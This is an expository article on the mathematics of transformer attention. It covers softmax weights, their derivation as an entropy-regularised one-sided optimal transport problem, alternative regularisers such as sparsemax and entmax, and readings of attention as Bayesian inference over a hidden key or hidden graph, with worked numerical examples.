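# Transformer attention as optimisation or inference

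## How an attention layer computes its weights, and what it means to call that inference

Attention is the operation by which a transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, combines information from different positions in its input. For each position, an attention layer computes non-negative weights that sum to one over the positions it can draw on, then uses them to average vectors taken from those positions. The weights come from a function called softmax, which was adopted for practical reasons and which most engineers still regard as a practical choice. Some theorists argue that the weights also exactly solve an optimisation problem, or match the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to a hidden variable, or form part of a step that lowers an energy function.

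### Origins in translation

Attention arose in machine translation. In 2014, the usual neural translator had an encoder that compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector and a decoder that produced the translation from that vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, conjectured that the single vector was a bottleneck, and gave the decoder access to one vector per source word instead. Before each word of the translation, a small network scored every source position, softmax turned the scores into weights, and the decoder received the weighted average of the source vectors. For models trained on English–French sentences of up to 50 words, the change raised BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

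They called the result a soft alignment. A hard alignment ties each word of the translation to particular source words. This causes trouble when translating a phrase like "the man" into "l'homme", because the right French article depends on the noun that follows, so linking the article to "the" alone is not enough. A soft alignment can give weight to both "the" and "man".

The 2014 paper already contains a probabilistic reading. If each weight is the probability that the new word translates a given source word, the weighted average is an expected value over possible alignments. But Bahdanau and colleagues said they did not treat the alignment as a latent variable, meaning an unobserved quantity in a probability model. Their network computed the weights directly, and training adjusted them along with everything else. In a good deal of later theory, researchers try to restore the latent variable.

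Researchers soon replaced the small scoring network with a product of two vectors, which takes less computation, according to the textbook treatment *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026). Then, in *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrent network, which had processed the sentence word by word, and built a translation model around attention that they named the transformer. It scored 28.4 BLEU on English–German translation, more than 2 points above the best earlier systems.

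### The computation, step by step

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It represents the token at position i by a vector x_i, which also carries information about the position. In OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, this vector has 12,288 components. An attention layer multiplies x_i by each of three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, named after terms from database retrieval: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. In the usual explanation, given in *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (Bethencourt de León and Holm, 2026), the query describes the information that a position needs, the key is a descriptor to match queries against, and the value carries the information that goes into the output.

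Now fix one receiving position with query q. Its score for position j is the dot product of q with that position's key, which means multiplying the two vectors component by component and adding up the results:

s_j = q · k_j

The layer divides every score by a number τ, the temperature, and applies softmax, which exponentiates each scaled score and divides by the total:

p_j = exp(s_j/τ) / Σ_l exp(s_l/τ)

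The output for the receiving position is the weighted average of the values, Σ_j p_j v_j. Vaswani and colleagues set τ to √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key vector, to stop keys with many entries from producing extreme scores.

Suppose there are three keys with scores 2, 1 and 0, and τ = 1. The exponentials are about 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the weights are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the values were 10, 20 and 30, the output would be about 14.2. Only differences between scores matter, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same weights. At τ = 1, each extra point of score multiplies a key's weight relative to the others by about 2.718, and no key with a finite score ever gets a weight of exactly zero.

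The causal mask does produce weights of zero. A model that learns to predict the next token must not have access to that token during training, so the layer sets the score of every later position to −∞, whose exponential is 0. If the mask removed the third key in the example, the other two would receive all the weight, about 0.731 and 0.269.

A layer does all this several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own matrices. The 2017 transformer had 8 heads per layer and used queries and keys of length 64. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers, so it computes 9,216 separate sets of weights for every token. In the standard description, the layer stacks the heads' outputs and multiplies the stack by one more matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this is the same as running each head independently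 and adding up their contributions. They also separated what a head does into two parts. The queries and keys determine which positions information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what information moves. On its own, a theorem about softmax covers only the first part.

Finally, the layer adds its result to x_i, a step called the residual connection. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately and adds its own result, and the next layer takes the sum as input. (Transformers also rescale the vectors at each layer, which is called layer normalisation.) The additive form matters for the theory because many optimisation methods also take a step by adding a correction to the current vector.

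Current models often depart from this procedure. The blog post *LLMs are complicated now* (Ian, 2026) lists grouped-query, compressed, sparse, linear and sliding-window attention among the variants in use. Results about the softmax formula apply to these variants only to the extent that they keep it.

### The usual justification

In the standard heuristic explanation of the formula, as Litman (2025) describes it in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, the dot product is a natural measure of similarity and softmax is a differentiable proxy for argmax, the operation that picks the largest item. Argmax would give the three keys weights of 1, 0 and 0, and a slight change in the scores would not change those weights, so gradient-based training would have no signal for improving the queries and keys. With softmax, every small change in a score changes the weights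 slightly.

Even some people who favour Bayesian accounts of the transformer hold this reading. *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes the attention softmax as a lookup table and a differentiable argmax, and places the Bayesian computation in the feed-forward network. In *Attention*, Singh and Buckley (2023) oppose the database picture and instead describe attention as averaging over possible connections between tokens.

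The heuristic is sound but incomplete. It accounts for a smooth function that favours higher scores, but many functions fit that description. Squaring the three scores and dividing by the total would give weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, which also favours the first key, and the heuristic gives no reason to prefer exponentials to squares. Squaring would treat a score of −2 like a score of 2, but that objection doesn't rule out every other alternative. Softmax is also not always close to selecting only the highest-scoring key. In the example, it gives a third of the weight to the other two keys.

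### Probability vectors, entropy and KL divergence

A probability vector is a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one, such as (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). The probability simplex is the set of all probability vectors of a given length. For three keys it is a triangle. The corners are the vectors that put all the weight on one key, and the centre is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

Entropy measures how evenly a probability vector spreads its weight:

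H(p) = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

Entropy is measured in nats when using natural logarithms and in bits when using base-2 logarithms. It is 0 at each corner of the triangle and highest at the centre, where three equally weighted keys give log 3, or about 1.099 nats. The softmax weights in the example have an entropy of about 0.832 nats, which would correspond to an even spread over about 2.3 keys.

KL divergence, also called relative entropy, measures how far one probability vector p lies from another, π:

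KL(p‖π) = Σ_j p_j log(p_j/π_j)

The KL divergence between p and π is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Bethencourt de León and Holm describe it as the average extra information needed to encode outcomes drawn from p with a code designed for π. The divergence is about 0.266 nats from the example weights to the even spread, and about 0.309 nats in the other direction. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, and anyone using it in a formula has to specify which vector comes first.

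### Three claims under one name

In statistics, inference means working out probabilities for something unobserved from something observed. Chedid (2026) illustrates this in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* with the sentence "The scientist placed the sample in the refrigerator because it needed cooling." The unobserved variable is what "it" refers to. Bayes' rule starts from a prior probability for each candidate, multiplies it by the likelihood (how probable the evidence would be if that candidate were right) and rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the posterior probabilities. If the sample and the refrigerator have equal priors, and the words "needed cooling" are four times as probable when "it" refers to the sample as when it refers to the refrigerator, the posterior is 0.8 for the sample and 0.2 for the refrigerator.

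An attention head's weights, like posterior probabilities, are non-negative and sum to one over the candidates. Chedid cautions that this resemblance does not by itself make them posterior probabilities. Authors who call attention "optimal" or "Bayesian" may also be making any of at least three quite different claims.

The most modest claim is that the formula solves an optimisation problem. Litman proves that the softmax weights are the unique probability vector that best balances a high average score against high entropy, with τ controlling the trade-off. The result holds for any finite queries and keys, including those of an untrained network with random matrices. How much it explains is debatable, because with enough ingenuity one can construct an optimisation problem to fit almost any formula. Derivations of the weights as a posterior are likewise identities that hold under an assumed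 probability model, so the model's assumptions need examining.

Litman's problem varies the weights and holds the token vectors fixed. A stronger claim is that a layer's update changes the vectors themselves so as to lower an energy, a single number computed from all of them. The idea goes back to *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020), which identified transformer attention with the update rule of a Hopfield network, a model of memory that recovers a stored pattern by descending an energy. A proof can again support the claim, but only for layers that meet certain conditions. *Energy Transformer* (2023) points out that the Hopfield update can run repeatedly only if the keys stay constant, and that ordinary attention lacks a term needed to make its own energy fall. *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) obtains an exact gradient step by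 making keys share a matrix with values, and queries with outputs. A standard transformer learns these matrices separately. Anyone who makes the claim about a real model therefore has to show that the model meets the conditions, or compute the energy layer by layer and check whether it falls.

The most ambitious claim is that a trained network performs inference for its task. This cannot be derived from the formula, so testing it requires experiments in which the correct posterior is known. As Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) observe in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, ordinary text does not supply one, and a large model may have memorised the answers. They therefore trained small transformers on artificial tasks. In one, each sequence uses a fresh random one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. After four pairs have appeared, 16 outputs remain for the next input,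 so the correct prediction gives each of them a probability of 1/16, with an entropy of 4 bits. The experimenters can calculate the correct entropy at every position and compare the network's prediction with it. The network cannot have memorised all the pairings, because there are about 2.4 × 10^18 of them and training used 100,000. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to the function from inputs to predictions, and do not attribute to the network any uncertainty about its own parameters.

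Either claim can be true without the other. The first is true of an untrained transformer, which infers nothing about any task. Mamba, a recurrent design that does not match queries with keys, did very well in the same study at tracking the hidden state of a random process, so a network can perform inference for a task without softmax attention. This is partly because of the training objective. Language models are penalised by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, which favours the Bayesian prediction whatever the architecture. A match between a transformer's predictions and Bayes' rule is therefore only weak evidence on its own that the attention formula is responsible.

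Chedid shows that the model's next-token prediction may be poor even when the attention weights are true posterior probabilities and a head's output is the best available estimate of a hidden vector. That output is an average, which can lose distinctions the prediction depends on, and later layers may misuse the information it keeps.

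## Proof that softmax attention solves an entropy-regularised transport problem

Litman's proof that the softmax weights solve an optimisation problem takes about a page and uses mathematics much older than attention. Its terms come from optimal transport, the study of how to move mass from one set of places to another at the least cost. Attention corresponds to the usual transport problem with one part removed. That part matters, so it helps to see the full problem first.

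### Ordinary and entropic transport

Suppose two bakeries each produce one load of bread and two cafés each need one load. Sending a load from bakery A costs 1 if it goes to café 1 and 3 if it goes to café 2. From bakery B, the costs are 2 and 3. Café 1 is the cheaper destination for both bakeries, but it needs only one load. The cheapest arrangement is for A to supply café 1 and B to supply café 2, which costs 4 in total. The reverse arrangement would cost 5.

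A transport plan is a table of amounts P_ij, the mass moved from source i to target j at a cost of C_ij per unit. Each row must add up to what that source supplies, and each column to what that target demands. The ordinary optimal transport problem is to find the plan with the lowest total cost, Σ_ij P_ij C_ij. The best plan often uses only a few routes, and finding it is slow when there are many sources and targets.

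Entropic optimal transport adds a bonus for spreading the mass out. It minimises

Σ_ij P_ij C_ij − τ H(P)

where H is the entropy formula applied to the whole table and τ is a positive number that sets the size of the bonus. With τ = 1, each bakery sends about 0.622 of its load to the café it supplied before and 0.378 to the other one. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, proves that there is exactly one best plan for every positive τ, and that it puts some mass on every route as long as all the supplies and demands are positive. As τ shrinks towards zero, the plan approaches the cheapest one (or the most spread-out of the cheapest, if there are several). As τ grows, the costs matter less and less, and in the limit each source simply divides its mass in proportion to the demands.

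The best plan has the form P_ij = u_i exp(−C_ij/τ) v_j, with one factor u_i for each source and one factor v_j for each target. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds these factors by starting from the matrix with entries exp(−C_ij/τ), then alternately rescaling the rows and the columns to their required totals. Rescaling the rows generally changes the column totals, and vice versa, but the errors shrink to zero as the steps are repeated.

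### Dropping the demands

If the cafés can instead accept any amount, the bakeries no longer compete for space, so each can choose its deliveries independently. At τ = 1, A sends 0.881 of its load to café 1 and B sends 0.731. Café 1 receives 1.612 loads in total and café 2 receives 0.388.

These fractions are softmax weights, and attention has the same structure. In Litman's formulation, a query is a source with one unit of mass, the keys are the targets, and the cost of sending mass to key j is −s_j, so a high score means a cheap route. The problem fixes how much mass leaves the query but not how much reaches each key. Litman calls it one-sided, and notes that this is not an established term. For a single query, it is to minimise

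J(p) = −Σ_j p_j s_j − τ H(p)

over all probability vectors p. With n queries there are n units of mass to distribute, but no constraint links one query to another, so the problem splits into n separate ones. A causal mask just takes the later keys off the list of targets.

Lian (2026), in *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention*, gives the same result and identifies softmax as the first row rescaling in Sinkhorn's algorithm. An attention layer therefore solves the one-sided problem exactly, but performs only the first half of the first round for the two-sided problem.

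The two problems can have very different answers. With the same costs, bakery B sends most of its bread to café 1 in one problem and to café 2 in the other. Lian proves that in a language model with a causal mask, if every query sends out one unit and every key must receive exactly one, the one possible plan is for each token to attend only to itself. The last query is the only one that can attend to the last key, so it must give that key all its weight. The second-to-last key then has only one query that can supply it, and the same argument applies to each earlier token. Researchers who train these models with constraints on the keys therefore have to loosen the constraints.

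### The proof

A Lagrange multiplier is a standard device for minimising something subject to a constraint. Here the constraint is that the weights sum to one. Add λ(Σ_j p_j − 1) to J, and set the derivative with respect to each p_j to zero:

−s_j + τ(log p_j + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives log p_j = s_j/τ − 1 − λ/τ. The last two terms are the same for every key, so p_j is proportional to exp(s_j/τ). The weights must sum to one, so p_j = exp(s_j/τ)/Z with Z = Σ_l exp(s_l/τ), which is the softmax formula.

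The weights must also be non-negative, and the minimum satisfies this constraint automatically. The slope of p log p goes to minus infinity as p approaches zero, so giving a small enough weight to a key that had none always lowers J. Every key therefore has positive weight at the minimum. The minimum is also unique, because J is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction.

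Bethencourt de León and Holm prove something a little stronger. Write p* for the softmax vector. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives s_j = τ log p*_j + τ log Z. Substituting this for s_j in J and collecting terms gives

J(p) = τ · KL(p‖p*) − τ log Z

Only the KL divergence depends on p, and it is zero only at p = p*, so softmax is the unique optimum. The objective at any other weights p is worse than the optimum by exactly τ · KL(p‖p*).

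We can check the result on the earlier example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and τ = 1. The check is easier to follow if we flip the sign of the objective and maximise the average score plus the entropy.

| Weights | Average score | Entropy | Total | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax: 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.575 | 0.832 | 2.408 | 0 |
| Squared scores: 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 1.800 | 0.500 | 2.300 | 0.107 |
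| Uniform: 1/3 each | 1.000 | 1.099 | 2.099 | 0.309 |
| All on the first key: 1, 0, 0 | 2.000 | 0 | 2.000 | 0.408 |

In each row, the shortfall equals the KL divergence from those weights to the softmax weights (the totals are rounded). Squaring the scores, the alternative rule from the previous section, comes fairly close to the optimum. The objective is also very flat near its optimum, where moving one percentage point of weight from the first key to the second lowers the objective by only about 0.0003. A weighting rule can therefore differ slightly from softmax and still come very close to solving the problem.

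The proof holds for any fixed τ > 0, with each value defining a different version of the problem. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer τ = √d_k, a choice Litman describes as a principled heuristic.

### Other regularisers, other weights

The entropy term is a regulariser, a term that discourages extreme solutions. Replacing it with another regulariser gives a different way of computing attention weights. Eight years before Litman's derivation, Niculae and Blondel (2017), in *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention*, set out the general problem of maximising Σ_j p_j s_j − Ω(p), where Ω is a convex penalty. With no penalty, the solution is argmax. They require Ω to be strongly convex, meaning its upward curvature never falls below some fixed positive amount. This guarantees a unique solution that changes continuously with the scores.

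Half the sum of the squared weights is one such penalty, and it gives a method from 2016 called sparsemax. The solution is

p_j = max(0, s_j − θ)

with the threshold θ chosen to make the weights sum to one. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, θ is 1 and the weights are 1, 0 and 0. A key that leads all the others by a full point always takes everything. When the race is closer, sparsemax shares the weight out: scores of 1.2, 1 and 0 give 0.6, 0.4 and 0, where softmax would give about 0.472, 0.386 and 0.142. The zeros are possible because the squared penalty has a slope of zero at p = 0, unlike p log p, so a key with a low enough score doesn't earn even a first sliver of weight.

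Tsallis entropy, a generalisation of ordinary entropy with a parameter α, connects these two cases. The penalty is

Ω(p) = Σ_j (p_j^α − p_j) / (α(α − 1))

and the resulting weights go by the name of entmax. Setting α = 2 recovers sparsemax, and letting α approach 1 recovers softmax. At α = 1.5, the example scores give weights of about 0.831, 0.169 and 0.

It is also possible to keep the entropy and change what counts as spread out. Litman and Guo (2026), in *You Need Better Attention Priors*, start from the identity −H(p) = KL(p‖uniform) − log n, where n is the number of keys. Since log n is a constant, softmax attention already penalises the KL divergence from an even spread. Replacing the even spread with another distribution π, a prior over positions, gives the problem of minimising

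−Σ_j p_j s_j + τ · KL(p‖π)

Expanding the logarithm in the KL term turns this back into the original problem, with s_j + τ log π_j in place of each score. The solution is therefore

p_j = π_j exp(s_j/τ) / Σ_l π_l exp(s_l/τ)

When all the scores are equal, the weights are the prior. *Efficient Reasoning at Fixed Test-Time Cost via Length-Aware Attention Priors* (2026) contains the same theorem for scores already divided by τ.

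The existing method ALiBi (attention with linear biases) fits this form. It subtracts from each score a penalty proportional to the distance between the two tokens, so nearby tokens get more weight. Litman derives it by adding γ Σ_j p_j |i − j| to J, where i is the query's position and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This is equivalent to using a prior proportional to exp(−γ|i − j|/τ). If the query in the running example is at the third key's position, the keys are at distances 2, 1 and 0. With γ = 1, the penalties cancel the scores, and each key gets a third of the weight.

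Litman describes this as a Bayesian update, with π as the prior, exp(s_j/τ) as the likelihood and p as the posterior. The arithmetic matches Bayes' rule, but the transport derivation includes no probability model in which exp(s_j/τ) is a likelihood.

### The log-sum-exp potential

The best total in the table, 2.408, is τ log Z. As a function of the scores, this quantity is called log-sum-exp:

φ(s) = τ log Σ_l exp(s_l/τ)

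The scaled log-sum-exp of the scores, τ log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ), is a smoothed version of their maximum. With n keys, it lies between the highest score and the highest score plus τ log n, so it approaches the maximum as τ goes to zero.

By the envelope theorem, the derivative of φ with respect to s_j is the attention weight p_j. Raising s_j directly raises the average score at rate p_j. It also changes the optimal weights, but at an optimum a small change in the weights has no first-order effect on the total, so only the direct effect counts. If the first score in the example rises from 2 to 2.1, φ rises from 2.408 to 2.475, an increase of about 0.068, which is close to 0.1 times the first key's weight of 0.665.

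A function whose gradient gives some quantity of interest is called a potential for it, so φ is a potential for the attention weights. Litman arrives at φ by way of the dual problem, a companion problem in which the unknown is the Lagrange multiplier instead of the weights. This gives another way to write softmax:

p_j = exp((s_j − φ)/τ)

A key's weight depends on how far its score falls below φ. The first key's score of 2 is 0.408 below φ, so its weight is exp(−0.408) ≈ 0.665.

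The same approach works with penalties other than entropy. Niculae and Blondel show that every strongly convex penalty has its own smoothed maximum, whose gradient gives the corresponding weights. Entropy has the advantage of giving a simple closed formula.

### The gradient during training

Litman makes the bolder claim that backpropagation through softmax attention amounts to an optimal policy update. Backpropagation computes how the training loss L, which measures the network's error, would respond to a small change in each parameter. The claim rests on an exact identity.

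Let the usefulness of key j be u_j = −∂L/∂p_j, the rate at which the loss would fall if the key got more weight. Since the head's output is Σ_j p_j v_j, u_j depends on how well the value vector v_j lines up with the change in output that would reduce the loss.

Scores affect the loss only through the weights. When s_j rises, p_j rises at a rate of p_j(1 − p_j)/τ, and the weight of every other key k falls at a rate of p_k p_j/τ. Multiplying each of these rates by −u_k and adding them up gives

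∂L/∂s_j = −(p_j/τ)(u_j − ū)

where ū = Σ_k p_k u_k is the average usefulness under the current weights. Gradient descent steps in the opposite direction to the gradient, so it raises the scores of keys that are more useful than average and lowers the rest.

Suppose the three keys in the example have usefulness 0, 1 and 3. Their softmax-weighted average is about 0.515, so their advantages over it are −0.515, 0.485 and 2.485. Multiplying each advantage by its key's weight gives score changes proportional to −0.342, 0.119 and 0.224. The third key has about five times the advantage of the second, but its score rises less than twice as much because it starts with so little weight.

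The same expression appears in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take. A policy is a probability distribution over actions, and a policy gradient method raises the probability of actions that earn more than the average reward. Litman equates the attention gradient with one such method, REINFORCE with a baseline, and concludes that backpropagation here carries out a "sophisticated and rational Optimal Control strategy".

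The identity is correct, but the conclusion goes too far. REINFORCE samples an action, observes the reward for that action alone, and subtracts a baseline to reduce the noise in its gradient estimates. In an attention layer, every key contributes to the output and backpropagation computes every u_j exactly, so there is no sampling noise for a baseline to reduce. The average ū appears in the formula only because the weights must sum to one, so raising one lowers the others. The rewards are also less stable than in the simplest reinforcement learning problems, because the loss depends on the blended output, and the usefulness of each key can change when the weights change.

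Even where the analogy is exact, the update is not optimal in any strong sense. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) studied a learner that chooses among a fixed set of actions with fixed rewards and has the true gradient. As in attention, the update for each action is that action's probability times its advantage. They prove that after t steps the gap between the learner's average reward and the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and that this update can't improve on that rate by more than a constant factor.

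They also show how such a learner can get stuck. In one example, the rewards are 5, 4 and 4, and the best action has a very low probability. If that probability is 1%, the expected reward is 0.99 below the maximum, but the gradient has a length of only about 0.012, so the learner improves slowly when it has the most to gain. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) shows that learning can be even slower.

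Mei and colleagues found that adding entropy to the learner's objective makes learning much faster, with the error shrinking exponentially, although the learner now approaches the best policy under the modified objective. This faster rate requires entropy in the objective that training optimises, and the usual language-modelling loss has no term for the entropy of attention. The entropy in J governs how scores become weights, so the fact that softmax maximises an entropy-regularised objective doesn't imply that attention learns at this rate. The exact rates don't carry over to transformers in any case, because the learner in these proofs adjusts its scores directly, while a transformer adjusts the matrices that produce them.

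Litman gives one more reason for calling the update sophisticated, which is that it takes account of the geometry of probability distributions. Equal changes in the scores can change the weights by very unequal amounts, and a matrix called the Fisher information matrix, F, measures this. For attention,

F = (diag(p) − ppᵀ)/τ²

where diag(p) is the matrix with the weights along its diagonal and pᵀ is p written as a row. A method called natural gradient descent corrects for the unevenness by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of F. Litman proves that the ordinary gradient with respect to the scores is −τFu, and describes it as "manifold-aware" because F appears in it.

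But the theorem also shows that the ordinary gradient differs from the natural gradient. Natural gradient descent would cancel F and move the scores in the direction of u, so in the example they would change in the proportions 0, 1 and 3. (Strictly, F has no inverse, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so the natural step is defined only up to such a shift.) Ordinary gradient descent keeps F, so a useful key with little weight gains slowly, which is the same weakness Mei and colleagues found.

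### How much the theorem explains

The result about the weights themselves doesn't need that correction, but it isn't new. Physicists know it as the Gibbs variational principle, by which the distribution that best balances low energy against high entropy has the exponential form. Litman acknowledges that the link between softmax and maximum entropy is classic, citing a 1957 paper by the physicist Edwin Jaynes, and presents the work as a restatement in terms of transport.

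Ordinary transport is difficult mostly because sources compete for the same targets. The one-sided problem has no such competition, and without the entropy term each query would send all its mass to its highest-scoring key. For the standard formula, the main benefit of the transport view is that it highlights the missing constraint on the keys and so suggests restoring some version of it.

The theorem also holds however the scores are computed. The score s_j enters the proof only through the cost, −s_j, and the proof never uses the fact that it is a dot product. The theorem therefore can't explain why comparing queries with keys by a dot product works well. It doesn't constrain how training sets the query, key and value matrices either, and the value vectors don't appear in J. If the scores favour the wrong tokens, softmax still optimally trades off those scores against entropy.

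The earlier objection, that one can find an objective for almost any formula, is more basic, and the squaring rule is an example. If key j has cost −2 log|s_j| (infinite when s_j = 0) and τ = 1, the same proof gives weights proportional to exp(2 log|s_j|) = s_j². So the squaring rule also solves a one-sided entropic transport problem exactly. More generally, the weights w produced by any rule minimise KL(p‖w) over p, so we learn nothing about a rule from the fact that its weights minimise this objective.

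Softmax has a better claim than this because its objective is simple. The benefit of a key is its score, with no logarithm or other transformation, and when we pair that with ordinary entropy, softmax is the only solution. But we still have to justify using entropy. Jaynes argued that, among all the distributions consistent with what we know, we should choose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would assume something we don't know. Softmax gives the weights with the highest entropy among all probability vectors with the same average score. For instance, the weights 0.6, 0.375 and 0.025 have the same average score as the softmax weights in the example, 1.575, but their entropy is 0.767, compared with 0.832 for softmax.

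This principle is reasonable for someone assigning probabilities under uncertainty, but it is less obvious why it should apply to a component inside a network, whose function is to pass on whatever helps the later layers. Attention also works without the entropy term. Niculae and Blondel trained models with several other penalties and got results comparable to softmax or better.

Those experiments also support the best reply to the objection of triviality, that a good objective can lead to designs nobody would have reached by adjusting the formula. Niculae and Blondel derived a method called fusedmax from their general problem. It adds to the sparsemax penalty a second penalty for every difference between the weights of neighbouring words, so the model tends to give equal weight to runs of words. A related method, oscarmax, encourages equal weights for groups of words that needn't be adjacent.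 They tested the new methods on machine translation, sentence summarisation and textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. On summarisation and entailment, they report better results than with softmax or sparsemax, and fusedmax beat both on summarisation. However, the new methods are more complicated to compute. Fusedmax takes two exact steps instead of one formula, and the corresponding shortcut for oscarmax is only approximate, as they acknowledged in a correction to the published paper.

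Fusedmax is persuasive because the objective came before the method. Sparsemax and ALiBi are weaker evidence, since both existed before Litman derived them from the transport problem, and recovering a known method is much easier than finding a new one. The transport view has since led to new designs, including the trainable priors that Litman and Guo built by replacing the uniform distribution in the KL term. Even when such a design works, its objective may not be the reason. When Lian trained models with a partial constraint on the keys, most of the benefit seemed to come from a preference for nearby tokens that the constraint happened to create.

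## Derivations of attention as averaging over a hidden variable

Other researchers start with a probability model, which the transport derivation lacks. They assume that exactly one key is relevant to each query and that its identity is hidden. Each attention weight is then the probability that its key is the relevant one, and the head's output is the average of the values weighted by these probabilities.

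### The relevant key as a hidden variable

Let J be the position of the relevant key. Position j has a prior probability π_j, which does not depend on the query, and a likelihood ℓ_j, which measures how probable the observed query is if J = j. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability that J = j is proportional to π_j ℓ_j = exp(log π_j + log ℓ_j). Softmax therefore gives the posterior whenever each scaled score equals log π_j + log ℓ_j, up to a constant shared by all the keys.

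Suppose that the relevant position supplies some information, and that position j supplies v_j on average. The attention output, Σ_j p_j v_j, is then the expected information, or the posterior mean of the values. It has the smallest expected squared error of any single vector. Chedid points out that this also assumes that once we know the source, the query doesn't change our estimate of what the source supplies. If a source supplies 5 on average but the query reveals whether the current amount is above or below 5, the attention output is no longer the posterior mean.

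Chedid also distinguishes two ways of getting the probabilities. One is to define the probability of position j as its attention weight, which makes the output an expected value but doesn't use Bayes' rule. The other is to specify how the hidden position generates the query and derive the weights from that.

### Queries as noisy copies of keys

The usual way to specify this is to treat the query as a copy of the relevant key with random noise added to each entry. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the likelihood falls off with the squared distance between the query and the key:

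ℓ_j ∝ exp(−‖q − k_j‖²/2σ²)

This is a Gaussian mixture model, in which each data point comes from one of several bell-shaped clusters. Expanding the squared distance gives ‖q‖² + ‖k_j‖² − 2 q·k_j. The ‖q‖² term is the same for every key and cancels, which leaves

P(J = j | q) ∝ π_j exp(−‖k_j‖²/2σ²) exp(q·k_j/σ²)

The last factor is the one in softmax attention, with the noise variance σ² in place of the temperature τ. The middle factor penalises long keys, and ordinary attention has no such penalty.

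If all the keys have the same length, the penalty is the same for all of them and cancels, so plain softmax is the posterior under a uniform prior. *Improving Transformers with Probabilistic Attention Keys* (2021) makes this assumption and defends it on the grounds that many applications normalise queries and keys. But a standard transformer normalises the token vectors before multiplying them by the key matrix, and the multiplication generally makes the lengths unequal again.

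Gabbur, Bilkhu and Movellan (2021), in *Probabilistic Attention for Interactive Segmentation*, instead chose a prior that cancels the penalty. For the version above, this prior is π_j ∝ exp(‖k_j‖²/2σ²), which gives more weight to keys with larger norms.

The effect can be large even with one-dimensional vectors. Suppose the keys are 1 and 2, the query is 1, and σ² = τ = 1.

| | Key 1 | Key 2 |
|---|---|---|
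| Score | 1 | 2 |
| Posterior with a uniform prior | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| Plain softmax | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| Prior that plain softmax implies | 0.182 | 0.818 |

The query is identical to the first key, yet plain softmax gives most of the weight to the second. To read these weights as a posterior, we have to assume that, before the query was seen, the second key was about 4.5 times as likely to be relevant as the first. If the second key's length were 4 instead of 2, we would have to assume it was about 1,800 times as likely.

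A preference for long keys may be reasonable, since a network could learn to give important tokens long keys. But Gabbur and colleagues chose the prior that gives the standard formula, and the derivation provides no independent reason for the preference.

Their model did help with interactive segmentation, where a person clicks on an image to correct a program's outline of an object. Because the model treats queries as data scattered around the keys, it gives a rule for moving each key towards the queries that probably came from it. With no corrective clicks, this adjustment improved the overlap with the correct outline by about 10 percentage points.

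### Edges between tokens

When attention is derived from a Gaussian mixture, the keys are fixed centres and the queries are data. This suits cross-attention, in which one sequence supplies the queries and another the keys, as in translation. In self-attention, every token supplies both a query and a key, so the tokens do not divide naturally into centres and data.

Singh and Buckley, in *Attention as Implicit Structural Inference*, use a hidden graph instead. The tokens are its nodes, and an edge from token j to token i means that j is relevant to i. Their model is a pairwise Markov random field, in which the probability of a set of tokens and edges is proportional to the exponential of a sum, with one term for each token and one for each edge. The term for an edge is the score between its two tokens. Each query has exactly one incoming edge, which under the prior is equally likely to come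 from any key.

Once the tokens are known, the terms that depend only on them are the same for every graph and cancel. The probability of an edge from token j to token i is then proportional to the exponential of its score, as in softmax. If each of ten tokens has one incoming edge, which can come from any of the ten, there are 10 billion possible graphs. But the edges are independent given the tokens, so the calculation splits into ten separate softmaxes, one for each receiving token. Averaging the values of the tokens j under these probabilities gives the attention output for token i.

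Changing the prior over edges gives other kinds of attention. Ruling out some edges gives sparse attention, and a prior that depends on distance, like the one behind ALiBi, gives relative position encodings. Another example is slot attention, which sorts the parts of an image into a few slots, ideally one per object. Here each image part has one edge to a slot, so softmax runs over the slots and they compete for the parts. Singh and Buckley list slot attention among the mechanisms that mixture models do not capture. This is doubtful, because an earlier version of their paper describes slot attention as exactly equivalent to a step in fitting a Gaussian mixture. They have a stronger case that mixture models do not capture self-attention.

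Singh and Buckley also use the graph to design a new form of attention, in which a token draws on its neighbour's neighbour as well as its neighbour. This replaces the matrix of attention weights P with P + P². They tested it on an artificial task with ten tokens, in which the answer depended on two linked tokens. One layer of ordinary self-attention could not learn the task, while one layer of the new version performed almost as well as two ordinary layers.

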